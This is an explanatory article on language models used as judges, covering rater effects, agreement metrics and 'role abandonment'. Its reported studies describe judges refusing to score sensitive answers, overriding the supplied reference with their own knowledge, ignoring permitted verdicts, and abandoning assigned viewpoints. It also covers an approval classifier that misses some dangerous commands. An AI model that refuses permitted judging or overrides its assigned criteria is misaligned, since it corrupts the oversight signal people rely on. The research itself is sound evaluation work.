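# Role abandonment and rater effects in language models used as judges

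## What a language model judge does and how human raters go wrong

A language model judge is a language model that scores, compares or approves work, such as a student's essay, another model's answer, or a command that a software agent is about to run. Developers adopted these judges because human experts are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes a story or a set of instructions good. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as an attempt to combine the judgment of experts with the scale of automatic metrics.

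People who use a judge rely on its oversight signal, which is the information its verdicts give about true quality or safety. The judge can weaken that signal by rating badly, for instance by marking too harshly or letting one impression influence every mark. Psychologists have catalogued such patterns in human raters for a century and now call them rater effects. The judge can also stop judging, or judge from a position that nobody assigned to it. This problem is called role abandonment and has a much shorter history.

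### From prompt to verdict

A judging call starts with a prompt. Somebody writes instructions, adds a rubric that lists the criteria and the levels of the scale, often adds a reference answer, and pastes in the work. The model then writes text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and may reason at length before it reaches a verdict. A program finds the verdict in that text and passes it on. Gu and colleagues compress the process into one line:

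$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here *x* is the work, *C* the context of instructions and rubric, ⊕ the step that combines them, *P* the model's probability distribution over text, and *E* the evaluation. The arrow assumes that the model's output is an evaluation, but the model produces text that is probable given the prompt, and that text may not contain a verdict.

A judge gives its verdict in one of four formats. It can give a score on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, answer a yes-or-no question, pick the better of two answers (sometimes with the option of a tie) or, more rarely, choose from a list. An approval is a yes-or-no verdict that determines whether an action goes ahead.

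The judging format affects how much a judge can express. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges were more accurate when they compared two items than when they scored each one separately. The stronger judge's scores bunched at the ends of the scale, where 274 descriptions got a 0 and 731 got a 9, so half the pairs tied. Its rankings tied only 2.7% of the time. But comparison cannot replace scoring everywhere, because rubric-based grading and educational feedback need an absolute mark (*RealMath-Eval*, 2026).

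Even a careful rubric leaves some terms open to interpretation. "Harmful", for example, might mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model settles on one meaning where several are legitimate. A judge can therefore apply criteria the rubric's author never intended, and the score alone won't reveal this.

### Where the verdict goes

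A benchmark table averages a judge's verdicts for each model, and readers mostly care about how the models rank. A judge that scores every model ten points too low doesn't change the ranking. Verbosity bias, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026) defines as a preference for longer responses regardless of content, can distort it a lot because it affects some models' scores more than others.

A developer can use a judge's verdicts as rewards, so that another model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, or can sample several answers to one prompt and keep the one with the top score. Both uses depend on how well the judge distinguishes between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference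 scores, but picking its top-scored answer for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have brought.

Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts, since the judge and the reference both rated answers to some prompts as weak, whoever wrote them. Within a single prompt the correlation fell to 0.27, and about two thirds of the pairs tied. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, which included some easy ones, comparing answers directly raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. Landesberg studied selection, not training, but training that rewards one answer over another for the same prompt would rely on the same weak signal.

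When a judge approves or blocks actions, single mistakes matter more than averages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests when Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked by default before running a command. Anthropic has since made an automatic classifier the default reviewer on most of its plans. An early version ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The 11% it missed still matter, because correct refusals don't undo the damage from an approved command that deletes a database. A judge that is slightly too lenient is therefore dangerous here, even if it ranks actions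 by risk perfectly.

### Two teachers and five essays

Suppose two teachers, Marta and Owen, mark the same five essays, giving each essay separate marks from 1 to 6 for argument, structure and grammar. We assume Marta's marks are sound. The table lists her marks in that order, beside three versions of Owen's.

| Essay | Marta | Owen, severe | Owen, halo | Owen, central tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
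| A | 6, 4, 3 | 5, 3, 2 | 6, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 3 |
| B | 5, 3, 5 | 4, 2, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 3, 4 |
| C | 4, 5, 2 | 3, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 3 |
| D | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4 |
| E | 2, 4, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 4, 3 |

Severity is a tendency to score the same work lower than other raters would, and leniency is the opposite. The severe Owen takes a point off everything. Halo means that scores on separate criteria agree more than the work warrants. Owen forms a view of the argument and repeats it for structure and grammar, so a student with a fine argument and shaky grammar gets three sixes. Central tendency means avoiding the ends of the scale, as when Owen gives only 3s and 4s. Drift is a change in how a rater scores over time while the work and the instructions stay the same. Owen has drifted if he matches Marta in September but gives the same five essays the marks in the severe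 column in June.

Anthropic's testers may have shown something close to drift. Those who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people at different points in a session and does not follow anyone over time.

*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the study of halo to work by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. The old textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* repeats some of Thorndike's figures, which are correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets, and the ratings for intelligence correlated 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for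 character and 0.51 with those for physique. Physique and intelligence are unlikely to be that closely related. In 1922 Kingsbury described "high-low raters" and a fear of making distinctions, the forerunners of severity and central tendency.

By the late 1970s the vocabulary had become muddled. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles and found four statistical procedures for halo and three for leniency. The most popular test of leniency compared a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale, which makes any rater look lenient when the work is good. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003, with a second part in 2004) brought the definitions together and showed how to study five effects with one statistical model, which separates the rater's severity from the quality of the work. The effects were severity, central tendency,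 halo, randomness, and severity that varies with who or what the rater is marking. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) had already used a model from the same family to study drift, which is not among the five.

The table shows severity only because of the assumption about Marta; without it, she might be the lenient one. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, distinguishes two ways to settle this: comparing a rater with other raters, or with benchmark scores that experts have agreed on. If a whole panel is equally harsh, only the benchmark comparison will reveal it. The same choice arises with language models, and researchers have begun to apply the older methods to them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), for example, looks for severity, halo and instability between versions in 110,571 calls to language model essay graders.

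### When the judging stops

A rater effect distorts a judgement that the rater is still making. Every version of Owen in the table still gives marks that depend on what the students wrote, and someone who knows his habits can undo some of the damage. Adding a point to each mark in the severe column, for example, recovers Marta's marks. Halo and central tendency destroy more information, since nobody can recover the grammar marks from three identical numbers, but the argument marks remain.

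A rater who abandons the role replaces the judgement with something else. Suppose Owen returns the pile with an essay of his own on the set topic, or with a note that he would rather not mark it. Then there are no marks to correct. Or suppose the school appointed him as an examiner, but he marks as the students' friend, to cheer them up. His marks may look ordinary, but they measure how much encouragement he thinks each student needs. This is a little far-fetched for a teacher, but less so for a language model, whose output is text that need not contain a mark at all.

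Some cases could be either a rater effect or role abandonment, such as when a judge gives generous scores to answers it wrote itself. This could be what Eckes calls rater bias, in which a rater is harsher or more lenient depending on some identifiable aspect of the situation, and authorship could be one such aspect. If so, the judge might add a point to its own answers but still distinguish the good ones from the bad. But the judge may instead have shifted from assessing the answer to defending it, and then the score will stay high however bad the answer is.

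An experimenter could separate these possibilities by having the judge score a set of its own answers whose quality is already known from another source. If the scores track quality but are too high, the judge is lenient and a correction will work. If the scores stay the same regardless of quality, the judge has abandoned its role, at least when scoring its own work. Many real cases would probably fall between the two. A strong enough rater effect also removes all information about quality from the scores, so the distinction is more about what has gone wrong and what might fix it than about how much information remains.

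### Three measures of a judge

Researchers usually validate a judge by setting its scores beside human scores for the same work. Here are five answers, marked out of 100.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Judge | 40 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| Judge plus 20 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 100 | 90 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

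$$r = \frac{\sum h j}{\sqrt{\sum h^2 \cdot \sum j^2}}$$

For each answer, *h* is the human score's deviation from the human average, and *j* is the judge's score's deviation from the judge's own average. Suppose both averages are 60, the human deviations are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the judge's are −20, 0, −10, 20 and 10. The products of *h* and *j* add up to 800, and each set of squares adds up to 1,000, so *r* = 800/1,000 = 0.80. If the judge gives every answer 20 more points, its average also rises by 20, so the deviations and *r* stay the same. But the average distance from the human score grows from 8 points to 20, and with a pass mark of 55, two answers fail on the human scores and none fail on the judge's. For this reason *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, reports the absolute size of the errors and tests agreement on pass or fail separately.

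Kappa measures agreement on the mark itself, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce. In its plain form a near miss counts as a miss. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average penalty between the two raters' marks for the same essay, and *D*ₑ is the average penalty across every possible pairing of one rater's marks with the other's. The penalty is the distance between the marks in the linear version and the squared distance in the quadratic version. Marta and the severe Owen differ by exactly one point on each essay's argument, so *D*ₒ is 1 in both versions. Over the 25 possible pairings, the average distance is 1.8 and the average squared distance is 5. Linear kappa is 1 − 1/1.8 = 0.44, and quadratic kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Plain kappa is −0.19 because the two never agree exactly, and the correlation is 1.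 Because the results differ this much, it helps to check which version a paper used.

The same gap between correlation and agreement appears in real marking. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes examined trained raters of a German language test. Two of them marked the same 21 essays, and their marks had a correlation of 0.66 but a linear weighted kappa of only 0.22. One never gave a lower mark than the other, which points to a difference in severity rather than carelessness. Among language models, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) found in *Judge's Verdict* that 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also matched or exceeded the usual agreement between humans on plain kappa.

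AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits cases where the human verdict is either good or bad. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. With the pass mark at 55, answers 3, 4 and 5 are good and answers 1 and 2 are bad, which makes six pairs. The judge orders all but one correctly (it gave answer 3 a 50 and answer 2 a 60), so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A judge that gave everything the same score would get 0.5. Adding 20 points to every score doesn't change AUROC either, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that an approval threshold is in the right place.

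All three figures also depend on the human raters. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) reports quadratic weighted kappas of only 0.31 to 0.50 between trained raters who had scored machine-written summaries for OpenAI, partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. Averaging over a panel does not always solve the problem. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares one judge with two panels that had scored the same 1,600 summaries. Each panel's combined scores were reliable, but the judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with those of three experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

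## Judges that refuse, answer the question themselves or give no usable verdict

Correlation, kappa and AUROC can be computed only for items that have a verdict. Some items have none because the judge declined to score them or gave output that a program could not read as a score. Other verdicts look normal but answer a different question from the one in the prompt. These failures usually don't show up in a table of averages, but researchers can find them by comparing the raw output with the prompt.

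### Refusals

Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests, and this training can also make them refuse to judge answers to such requests. To test a small Brazilian Portuguese model, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, had Claude score answers to a set of Portuguese prompts from 1 to 10. Six of the prompts concerned safety. On two of those six, Claude refused to give a score for any of the six models under test, whatever the model had answered.

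The refusals were easy to overlook because Anthropic's service marks a refusal with a "stop reason" inside an otherwise normal response, so no error appeared. The scoring program averaged the four remaining items and printed the result as the safety score. When Menezes and colleagues searched their older results for the same marker, they found it in all eight files, and no report had mentioned it. They now print the number of scored items beside each average and recommend recording which items the judge refuses.

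Losing two prompts had a limited effect on the comparison between models, since the same two dropped out for every model. But four prompts are too few to separate the top two models, which averaged 9.00 and 9.75, and the lost prompts were presumably among the most sensitive.

It would be worse if a judge's refusals depended on the answer it was scoring. If one model declines to explain how to build a weapon and another explains it, a judge might score the first answer but refuse to score the second. The second model's average would then leave out its worst answers. Menezes and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they used only six prompts.

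A refusal is easy to confuse with a verdict that a program can't read, since neither yields a score. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, logged the two separately when they tested how 25 judges respond to rewordings of the same instruction. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, reports that the safety-first design of many models can make them less suitable as judges, particularly in low-resource languages. When a judge refuses because the material is sensitive, the unscored items are not a random sample.

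### What counts as a verdict

The parser, the program that extracts the verdict, needs rules for what to accept. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 judges to compare pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, and to write A, B or Tie on a labelled line for each criterion. Its parser accepts "Response A" for "A". If a judge copies out the options before choosing, as in "A/B/Tie: B", the parser takes the B. It rejects a line that still reads "A/B/Tie", contradictory decisions, and any output longer than 10,000 characters. It never infers a verdict from free text, so a judge that explains why A is better but leaves the line blank has given no verdict.

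On average, 76.9% of the judges' outputs followed the requested format exactly, but the tolerant parser recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts. The rate for individual judges ranged from 62.7% to 100%.

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small judges an easier task. Each judge saw a question, a reference and another model's solution, and had to call the solution correct or incorrect. The parser tries six rules in order and records "Undefined" if none fits. Depending on the judge, it could read 94.0% to 100% of verdicts with a 10-token limit and 95.3% to 100% with an 8,192-token limit. Models that always reason before answering used up all 10 tokens before reaching a verdict, so Laddha and colleagues tested them only with the higher limit.

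Three models served as judges in both studies. The table gives the share of their verdicts that the parser could read.

| Judge | One verdict, correct or incorrect (10 tokens) | Five verdicts, each A, B or Tie |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.99% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.98% | 74.3% |

A valid-verdict rate depends on the task, prompt and parser as well as the judge. Changing only the prompt's wording can change the rate a lot. On the English items in PRIMEAPE, the parser could read 99.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts with one prompt, 31.3% with another and 20.6% with a third. Mikhailov and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error, and the model's macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies A, B and ties, fell from 31.6 with the first prompt to 9.3 with the third. Much of that fall probably comes from verdict lines the model failed to fill in, so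 the 9.3 alone is weak evidence of poor judgement.

A readable verdict can still be worthless. With 10 tokens, Llama-3.2-1B gave a readable verdict 94% of the time but was right in only 43% of all cases. About 46% of its readable verdicts were right, while random guessing between the two possible answers would be right about 50% of the time.

### What missing verdicts do to an average

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 prompts and a judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. The 80 ordinary answers deserve an average of 8, and the 20 sensitive ones an average of 4. The true mean is

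$$\frac{80 \times 8 + 20 \times 4}{100} = 7.2$$

Now the judge refuses 15 of the sensitive answers, and the other five still average 4. A program that skips the gaps reports

$$\frac{80 \times 8 + 5 \times 4}{85} \approx 7.8$$

The model's mean score rises by more than half a point, although its answers have not changed. If the judge had refused 15 answers at random, the expected mean would have stayed at 7.2.

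The developer could treat the 15 gaps in several ways:

| Treatment of the 15 refused answers | Reported mean |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 7.8 |
| Give each the lowest score, 1 | 6.75 |
| Average each category, then weight it by its original size | 7.2 |
| Use a second judge with the same standard | 7.2 |
| Use a second judge that is 2 points more lenient | 7.5 |

Reporting the refusals takes almost no effort. Readers who see "7.8, with 15 of 20 sensitive answers unscored" know that the mean is incomplete and can calculate its possible range. If all 15 answers deserved a 1, the true mean would be 6.75, and if they all deserved a 10, it would be 8.1. Reporting by category allows the weighted estimate in the table. That estimate is exact here only because the five scored answers resemble the 15 refused ones. If the judge had refused the worst answers, the estimate would still be too high.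 *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of safety refusals, found more than 100 missing score files for each of three benchmarks of harmful requests. It follows a stricter rule and reports averages that depend on such scores only where the scores exist.

Counting a missing verdict as a failure makes sense when the judge is being tested, as in PRIMEAPE and SLMJURY, because returning a verdict is part of the judge's task. The rule also suits approvals, where a command without a verdict shouldn't run. But when the test measures the model being judged, the rule lowers that model's score because the judge refused. In the example, its mean drops to 6.75, almost as far from the true value as the inflated 7.8. If the judge refuses one model's answers more often than another's, the ranking can change as well.

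A second judge can supply real scores where the first gave none, but the average then mixes two standards. The developer can check for this by having both judges score some of the same answers. A second judge helps less with wrong verdicts, because judges often make the same mistakes. When one of the five best judges in PRIMEAPE was wrong, another was also wrong on 69% of the same comparisons, against 38% overall. A majority vote of the five always produced a valid verdict, but its macro-F1 was 48.9, slightly below the best single judge's 49.4.

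Most evaluations should probably first report missing verdicts by category, then add a second judge for the categories where many are missing. People who want bad work to pass may deliberately provoke a judge into giving no usable verdict, which is another reason not to drop unscored items silently.

### Answering the question instead of marking the answer

Many judges are given a reference answer and told to grade against it. A judge that can answer the question itself may use its own answer instead. This goes unnoticed when the reference is correct, because both methods give the same verdict.

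Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, separated the two by changing the reference. One of their questions, about the best goalkeeper, had the reference answer Gianluigi Buffon. They replaced Buffon either with a plausible wrong answer, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, or with a random person who had never played football. They then generated one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement, and had 13 judges mark both answers against both references. For a judge that believes the answer is Buffon, the four cases look like this:

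| Reference | Answer | Verdict by the reference | Verdict by the judge's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect | Correct |

A judge that ignored the reference completely would be 100% accurate with the original references and 0% accurate with the swapped ones. Lee and colleagues measure the problem by the difference between the two accuracies.

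The differences were often large. With random replacements on SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the same questions, while a version that reasons before answering lost 13.8. Larger models within a family did not reliably do better. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, so not all judges have this weakness.

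GPT-4o's 49.8% is also well above zero. Across the judges, the losses were especially large in the third case, where the judge rejected an answer that matched the swapped reference. A judge that rejected every answer would score exactly 50% with swapped references. GPT-4o may therefore have accepted only answers that agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge, which would be a partial departure from the role.

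One variation suggests that the judges were not simply confused by odd references. Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge disagreed with the original reference and substituted the judge's own answer as the reference. The difference in accuracy almost disappeared. The difference was also larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which models presumably know less well.

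Prompting helped only partly. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66.2, but reduced the loss with plausible replacements from 22.0 to 17.8.

The most extreme figures come from a rather artificial test, since a human marker would also question an answer key that named a random person as the best goalkeeper. But GPT-4o still lost 8 to 22 points when the replacement answers were plausible. Real references go out of date, and some datasets deliberately include counterfactual ones. If a judge overrules these references without saying so, its score doesn't measure what the user asked it to measure.

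*Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem, in which a judge errs by not solving the task itself. The judge checks whether a software agent has completed a task by turning the task into a checklist, looking for evidence in the agent's log and ruling on each point. Bhonsle and colleagues barred it from solving the task to keep the roles of agent and judge separate. In one case, the agent had to find the first paper by a co-author of a 2015 article on menu design. The agent got it wrong, but the judge relied on the log and passed the answer. The paper concludes that a judge must perform the task itself to validate an answer.

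This is one example from an error analysis, and the study did not test a judge that solves the task first. The reasoning is still sound, because the agent's own log is not independent evidence that the agent was right. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues' judges had a reference answer and this one had only the agent's account. Without a trusted reference answer, the judge's own solution may be the only independent check, though the verdict is then no better than that solution. When there is a reference answer, the judge's solution could still help to flag a possible error in it, provided that the judge reports the disagreement to a person and grades by the reference answer in the meantime.

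Exam scores did not predict how models marked essays in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026). Eight models answered three questions from a mock Thai bar examination and also marked other candidates' essays. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, yet both leaned towards the same two of the three human examiners on the disputed essays. The study covered only eight models, and they had the official answer when marking, so the result is weak evidence about judges that must find the answer themselves.

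Another judge in that study, GPT-5.4 Mini, replaced the marking task with the easier one of checking the conclusion, although the official rules also cover the reasoning. Examiners disagreed over three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law. One examiner gave them 1 or 2 out of 10, the other two gave between 6 and 8, and GPT-5.4 Mini gave 7.5 or 8. In its comments, it consistently described a candidate's reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it still awarded a mark for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct.

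### Picking a side when the evidence conflicts

Some instructions explicitly allow the judge to give a verdict other than yes or no. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied fact-checking with four permitted verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. The judges received evidence that human annotators had collected for 150 claims, all labeled as conflicting evidence in the dataset. A panel of three judges, deciding by majority, returned supported or refuted on 18.7% of the claims. Four newer models, tested one at a time, did so on 21.3% to 48.0%.

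One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

These rates occurred even though the prompt described the conflicting label in detail, included an instruction not to reduce a conflict to one side, and gave three worked examples. When Xu used a neutral prompt that only named the four labels, the newer judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of the claims. Clear instructions reduce this error, but it remains a large problem.

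To test whether the judges had failed to notice the conflict, Xu showed each one the claim and the evidence again in a fresh conversation and asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they answered yes 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two judges failed a validity check on the question, so Xu draws no conclusion about them.

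A judge might notice a conflict when asked about it but overlook it when reaching a verdict. Xu therefore also had the judges list the evidence for and against each claim before ruling. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence against that side. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33, and its list included such evidence for 23.

The judges also picked a side at broadly similar rates when the right label was "not enough evidence", which suggests that they generally underuse verdicts that take no side. They resemble a rater like Owen, who also avoided part of the scale, though in his case it was the ends rather than the middle. Nobody has independently checked how reliable the dataset's conflicting labels are, and Xu did not complete a planned human review, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the dataset.

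Adding judges and requiring higher confidence were both disappointing remedies. In 13 of the 27 panel errors with complete votes, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to pick a side. Xu tried a rule that stopped the panel from picking a side if any judge voted "conflicting". This cut the error rate from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it was right to do so, so a confidence threshold could not separate the two cases well.

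## Judges that lose an assigned point of view

A panel of judges adds little to a single judge when its members make the same mistakes, as the best judges in PRIMEAPE often did. Some developers try to prevent this by giving each judge a different point of view, so that one looks for faults another would excuse. Assigning points of view only works if the judges keep them.

### Three readings of one political statement

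TRUST, a system that grades political statements, uses three judges with assigned points of view. The critical judge looks for weaknesses, the balanced judge takes no side, and the charitable judge looks for the strongest plausible reading. After a fact-checking model reports on a statement, the judges score it from −2 to +2 on Logos (the quality of its factual argument), Ethos (its respect for opponents and social groups) and Pathos (its emotional appeal).

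In Dietrich's *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), a simple program takes the median of the three scores on each dimension, weights the medians and converts the total into a grade from A to E. If the scores differ too much, each judge receives the other two judges' scores and reasoning and may revise its own, but must stay in its role.

In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) tested whether the judges stay in their roles. The judges evaluated 30 English statements five times each. Some were economic claims, for example that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses, and others were charged policy positions, such as ending affirmative action in government contracting. Another model, Mistral Large, then classified each judge's reasoning as an attempt to undermine the statement (critical), an attempt to legitimise it (charitable), or neither (balanced).

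### Four measures of departure from a role

Dietrich calls any departure from the assigned role "drift", even if nothing changes over time. The measures place the stances on a line, with critical at −1, balanced at 0 and charitable at +1. The Expected Drift Distance (EDD) is the average distance, over *N* texts, between *f*, the stance the classifier finds, and *a*, the stance the judge was supposed to take:

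$$\text{EDD} = \frac{|f_1 - a_1| + |f_2 - a_2| + \dots + |f_N - a_N|}{N}$$

The Directional Drift Index (DDI) keeps the sign, so a negative value means that the texts lean more critical than they should:

$$\text{DDI} = \frac{(f_1 - a_1) + (f_2 - a_2) + \dots + (f_N - a_N)}{N}$$

The Role Drift Index (RDI) covers only the charitable judge's failures. It is 0.5 if every failed text is balanced and 1 if every failed text is critical:

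$$\text{RDI} = \frac{2\,n_{\text{critical}} + n_{\text{balanced}}}{2\,(n_{\text{critical}} + n_{\text{balanced}})}$$

Entropy-based Role Stability (ERS) measures how widely the classifications of one judge's texts spread over the three stances, where *p*(*r*) is the share of texts with stance *r*:

$$\text{ERS} = -\sum_{r} p(r)\,\ln p(r)$$

The measure is 0 if all the texts take the same stance and about 1.10 if they are evenly divided among the stances, so a higher value means less stability, despite the measure's name. A judge assigned a charitable point of view would also get a 0 if all its texts were critical.

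Suppose a charitable judge writes ten texts, and the classifier calls six charitable, three balanced and one critical. Then

$$\text{EDD} = \frac{6 \times 0 + 3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2}{10} = 0.5 \qquad \text{RDI} = \frac{2 \times 1 + 3}{2 \times 4} = 0.625$$

The DDI is −0.5. For a charitable judge, it is always the negative of the EDD, because that role is at the end of the line and the judge can depart from it in only one direction. The DDI adds information beyond the EDD only for the balanced judge, whose departures in opposite directions can cancel out.

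### How often the judges kept their roles

With TRUST's original prompt, the classifier sorted the texts as follows:

| Assigned role | Model | Critical texts | Balanced texts | Charitable texts | Role kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Balanced | GPT-5.2 | 17 | 133 | 0 | 89% |
| Charitable | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 66 | 15 | 10% |

Each role was played by a different model, so the table can't show whether charity is the hardest role to keep or Claude is the model least likely to keep its assigned role. The 89% may also be partly due to GPT-5.2's wording. It described statements as "not verifiable as stated" in nearly every text, and the classifier's instructions define a balanced text as one that focuses on whether the statement is verifiable.

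Dietrich then revised the charitable prompt, instructing the judge to look for a valid core, an understandable intention or a legitimate political context even when the fact-check contradicted the statement. Claude and Mistral Large each played the charitable role with this prompt. The counts for Claude follow from the accuracy and EDD that Dietrich reports.

| Charitable judge | Critical texts | Balanced texts | Charitable texts | Total | Role kept |
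|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57 | 35 | 58 | 150 | 39% |
| Mistral Large | 15 | 33 | 96 | 144 | 67% |

Six of Mistral's runs are missing, but even if all six had failed, its rate would be 64%. A bigger problem is that the 150 texts cover only 30 statements, and repeated runs on one statement mostly gave the same result. Dietrich's significance tests treat the texts as independent, so they overstate how certain the difference is. Still, Mistral led by 15 to 36 points in all four combinations of two languages and two fact-checkers, so its advantage under this classifier is probably not due to chance.

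### Going neutral and switching sides

A charitable judge that becomes neutral affects the panel's median score less than one that becomes critical. Suppose the critical judge gives a statement −1 for Logos, the balanced judge 0 and the charitable judge +1, so the median is 0. If the charitable judge becomes neutral and gives 0, the median stays at 0. If it becomes critical and gives −1, the median falls to −1, because the panel now has two critics. But Dietrich classified the reasoning texts, not the scores, so it is unclear how many grades would change in practice.

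Claude turned critical in 57 of its 92 failures and Mistral in 15 of its 48, which gives RDIs of 0.81 and 0.66. This is a difference of degree, although Dietrich describes Claude as switching sides and Mistral as merely dropping the role.

The RDI is a poor guide on its own because it doesn't account for how often the judge fails. Claude failed in 90% of the texts under the original prompt and 61% under the revised one, yet its RDI works out slightly better under the original prompt (0.76, compared with 0.81). The EDD does reflect the improvement, falling from 1.36 to 0.99 under the revised prompt.

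### Do facts override roles?

Dietrich argues that a model abandons its role when the role conflicts with the model's own assessment of the facts. The main evidence is a breakdown by Logos score. The table shows Claude in the charitable role, with the revised prompt, alongside Gemini in a separate test of the critical role.

| Logos score | Charitable role kept (Claude) | Critical role kept (Gemini) |
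|---|---|---|
| −2 | no texts | 22 of 22 |
| −1 | 0 of 75 | 56 of 72 |
| 0 | 18 of 35 | 0 of 2 |
| +1 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 32 |
| +2 | no texts | 0 of 22 |

The Logos scores are not an independent measure of the facts, because the judge whose stance Dietrich was testing gave each score in the same run. A judge that opposes a statement for any reason will probably both score it low and write a critical text, so the table would look much the same even if the facts had played no part.

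Dietrich also argues that contradicting facts constrain a model more than supporting facts do, because the critic kept its role in 78% of the texts scored −1 while the charitable judge never did. But a score of −1 is the easy case for the critic and the hard case for the charitable judge. The critic's hard case is +1, and both judges failed to keep their roles every time in their hard cases.

The 10% under the original prompt is even weaker evidence. That prompt included a rule for every judge that the fact-check "ALWAYS takes precedence" over its training, and Dietrich acknowledges that the rule suppressed the charitable role. The role instructions themselves called for generosity towards ambiguous claims and borderline cases. A judge that criticised a clearly refuted statement was therefore more or less following the prompt, but the classifier counted this as a failure.

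A better test changes the facts that the judge receives and keeps the statement the same. Dietrich came close to this by replacing the Gemini fact-checker with one from the search company Perplexity. On a set of 30 German statements, Gemini found an average of 1.3 contradictions per statement and Perplexity found 2.5. Claude kept the charitable role in 48% of texts with Gemini and 33% with Perplexity, which fits the explanation. But Mistral's rate hardly changed in German, and Claude's rate on the English statements rose from 39% to 45%, though that increase could be due to chance.

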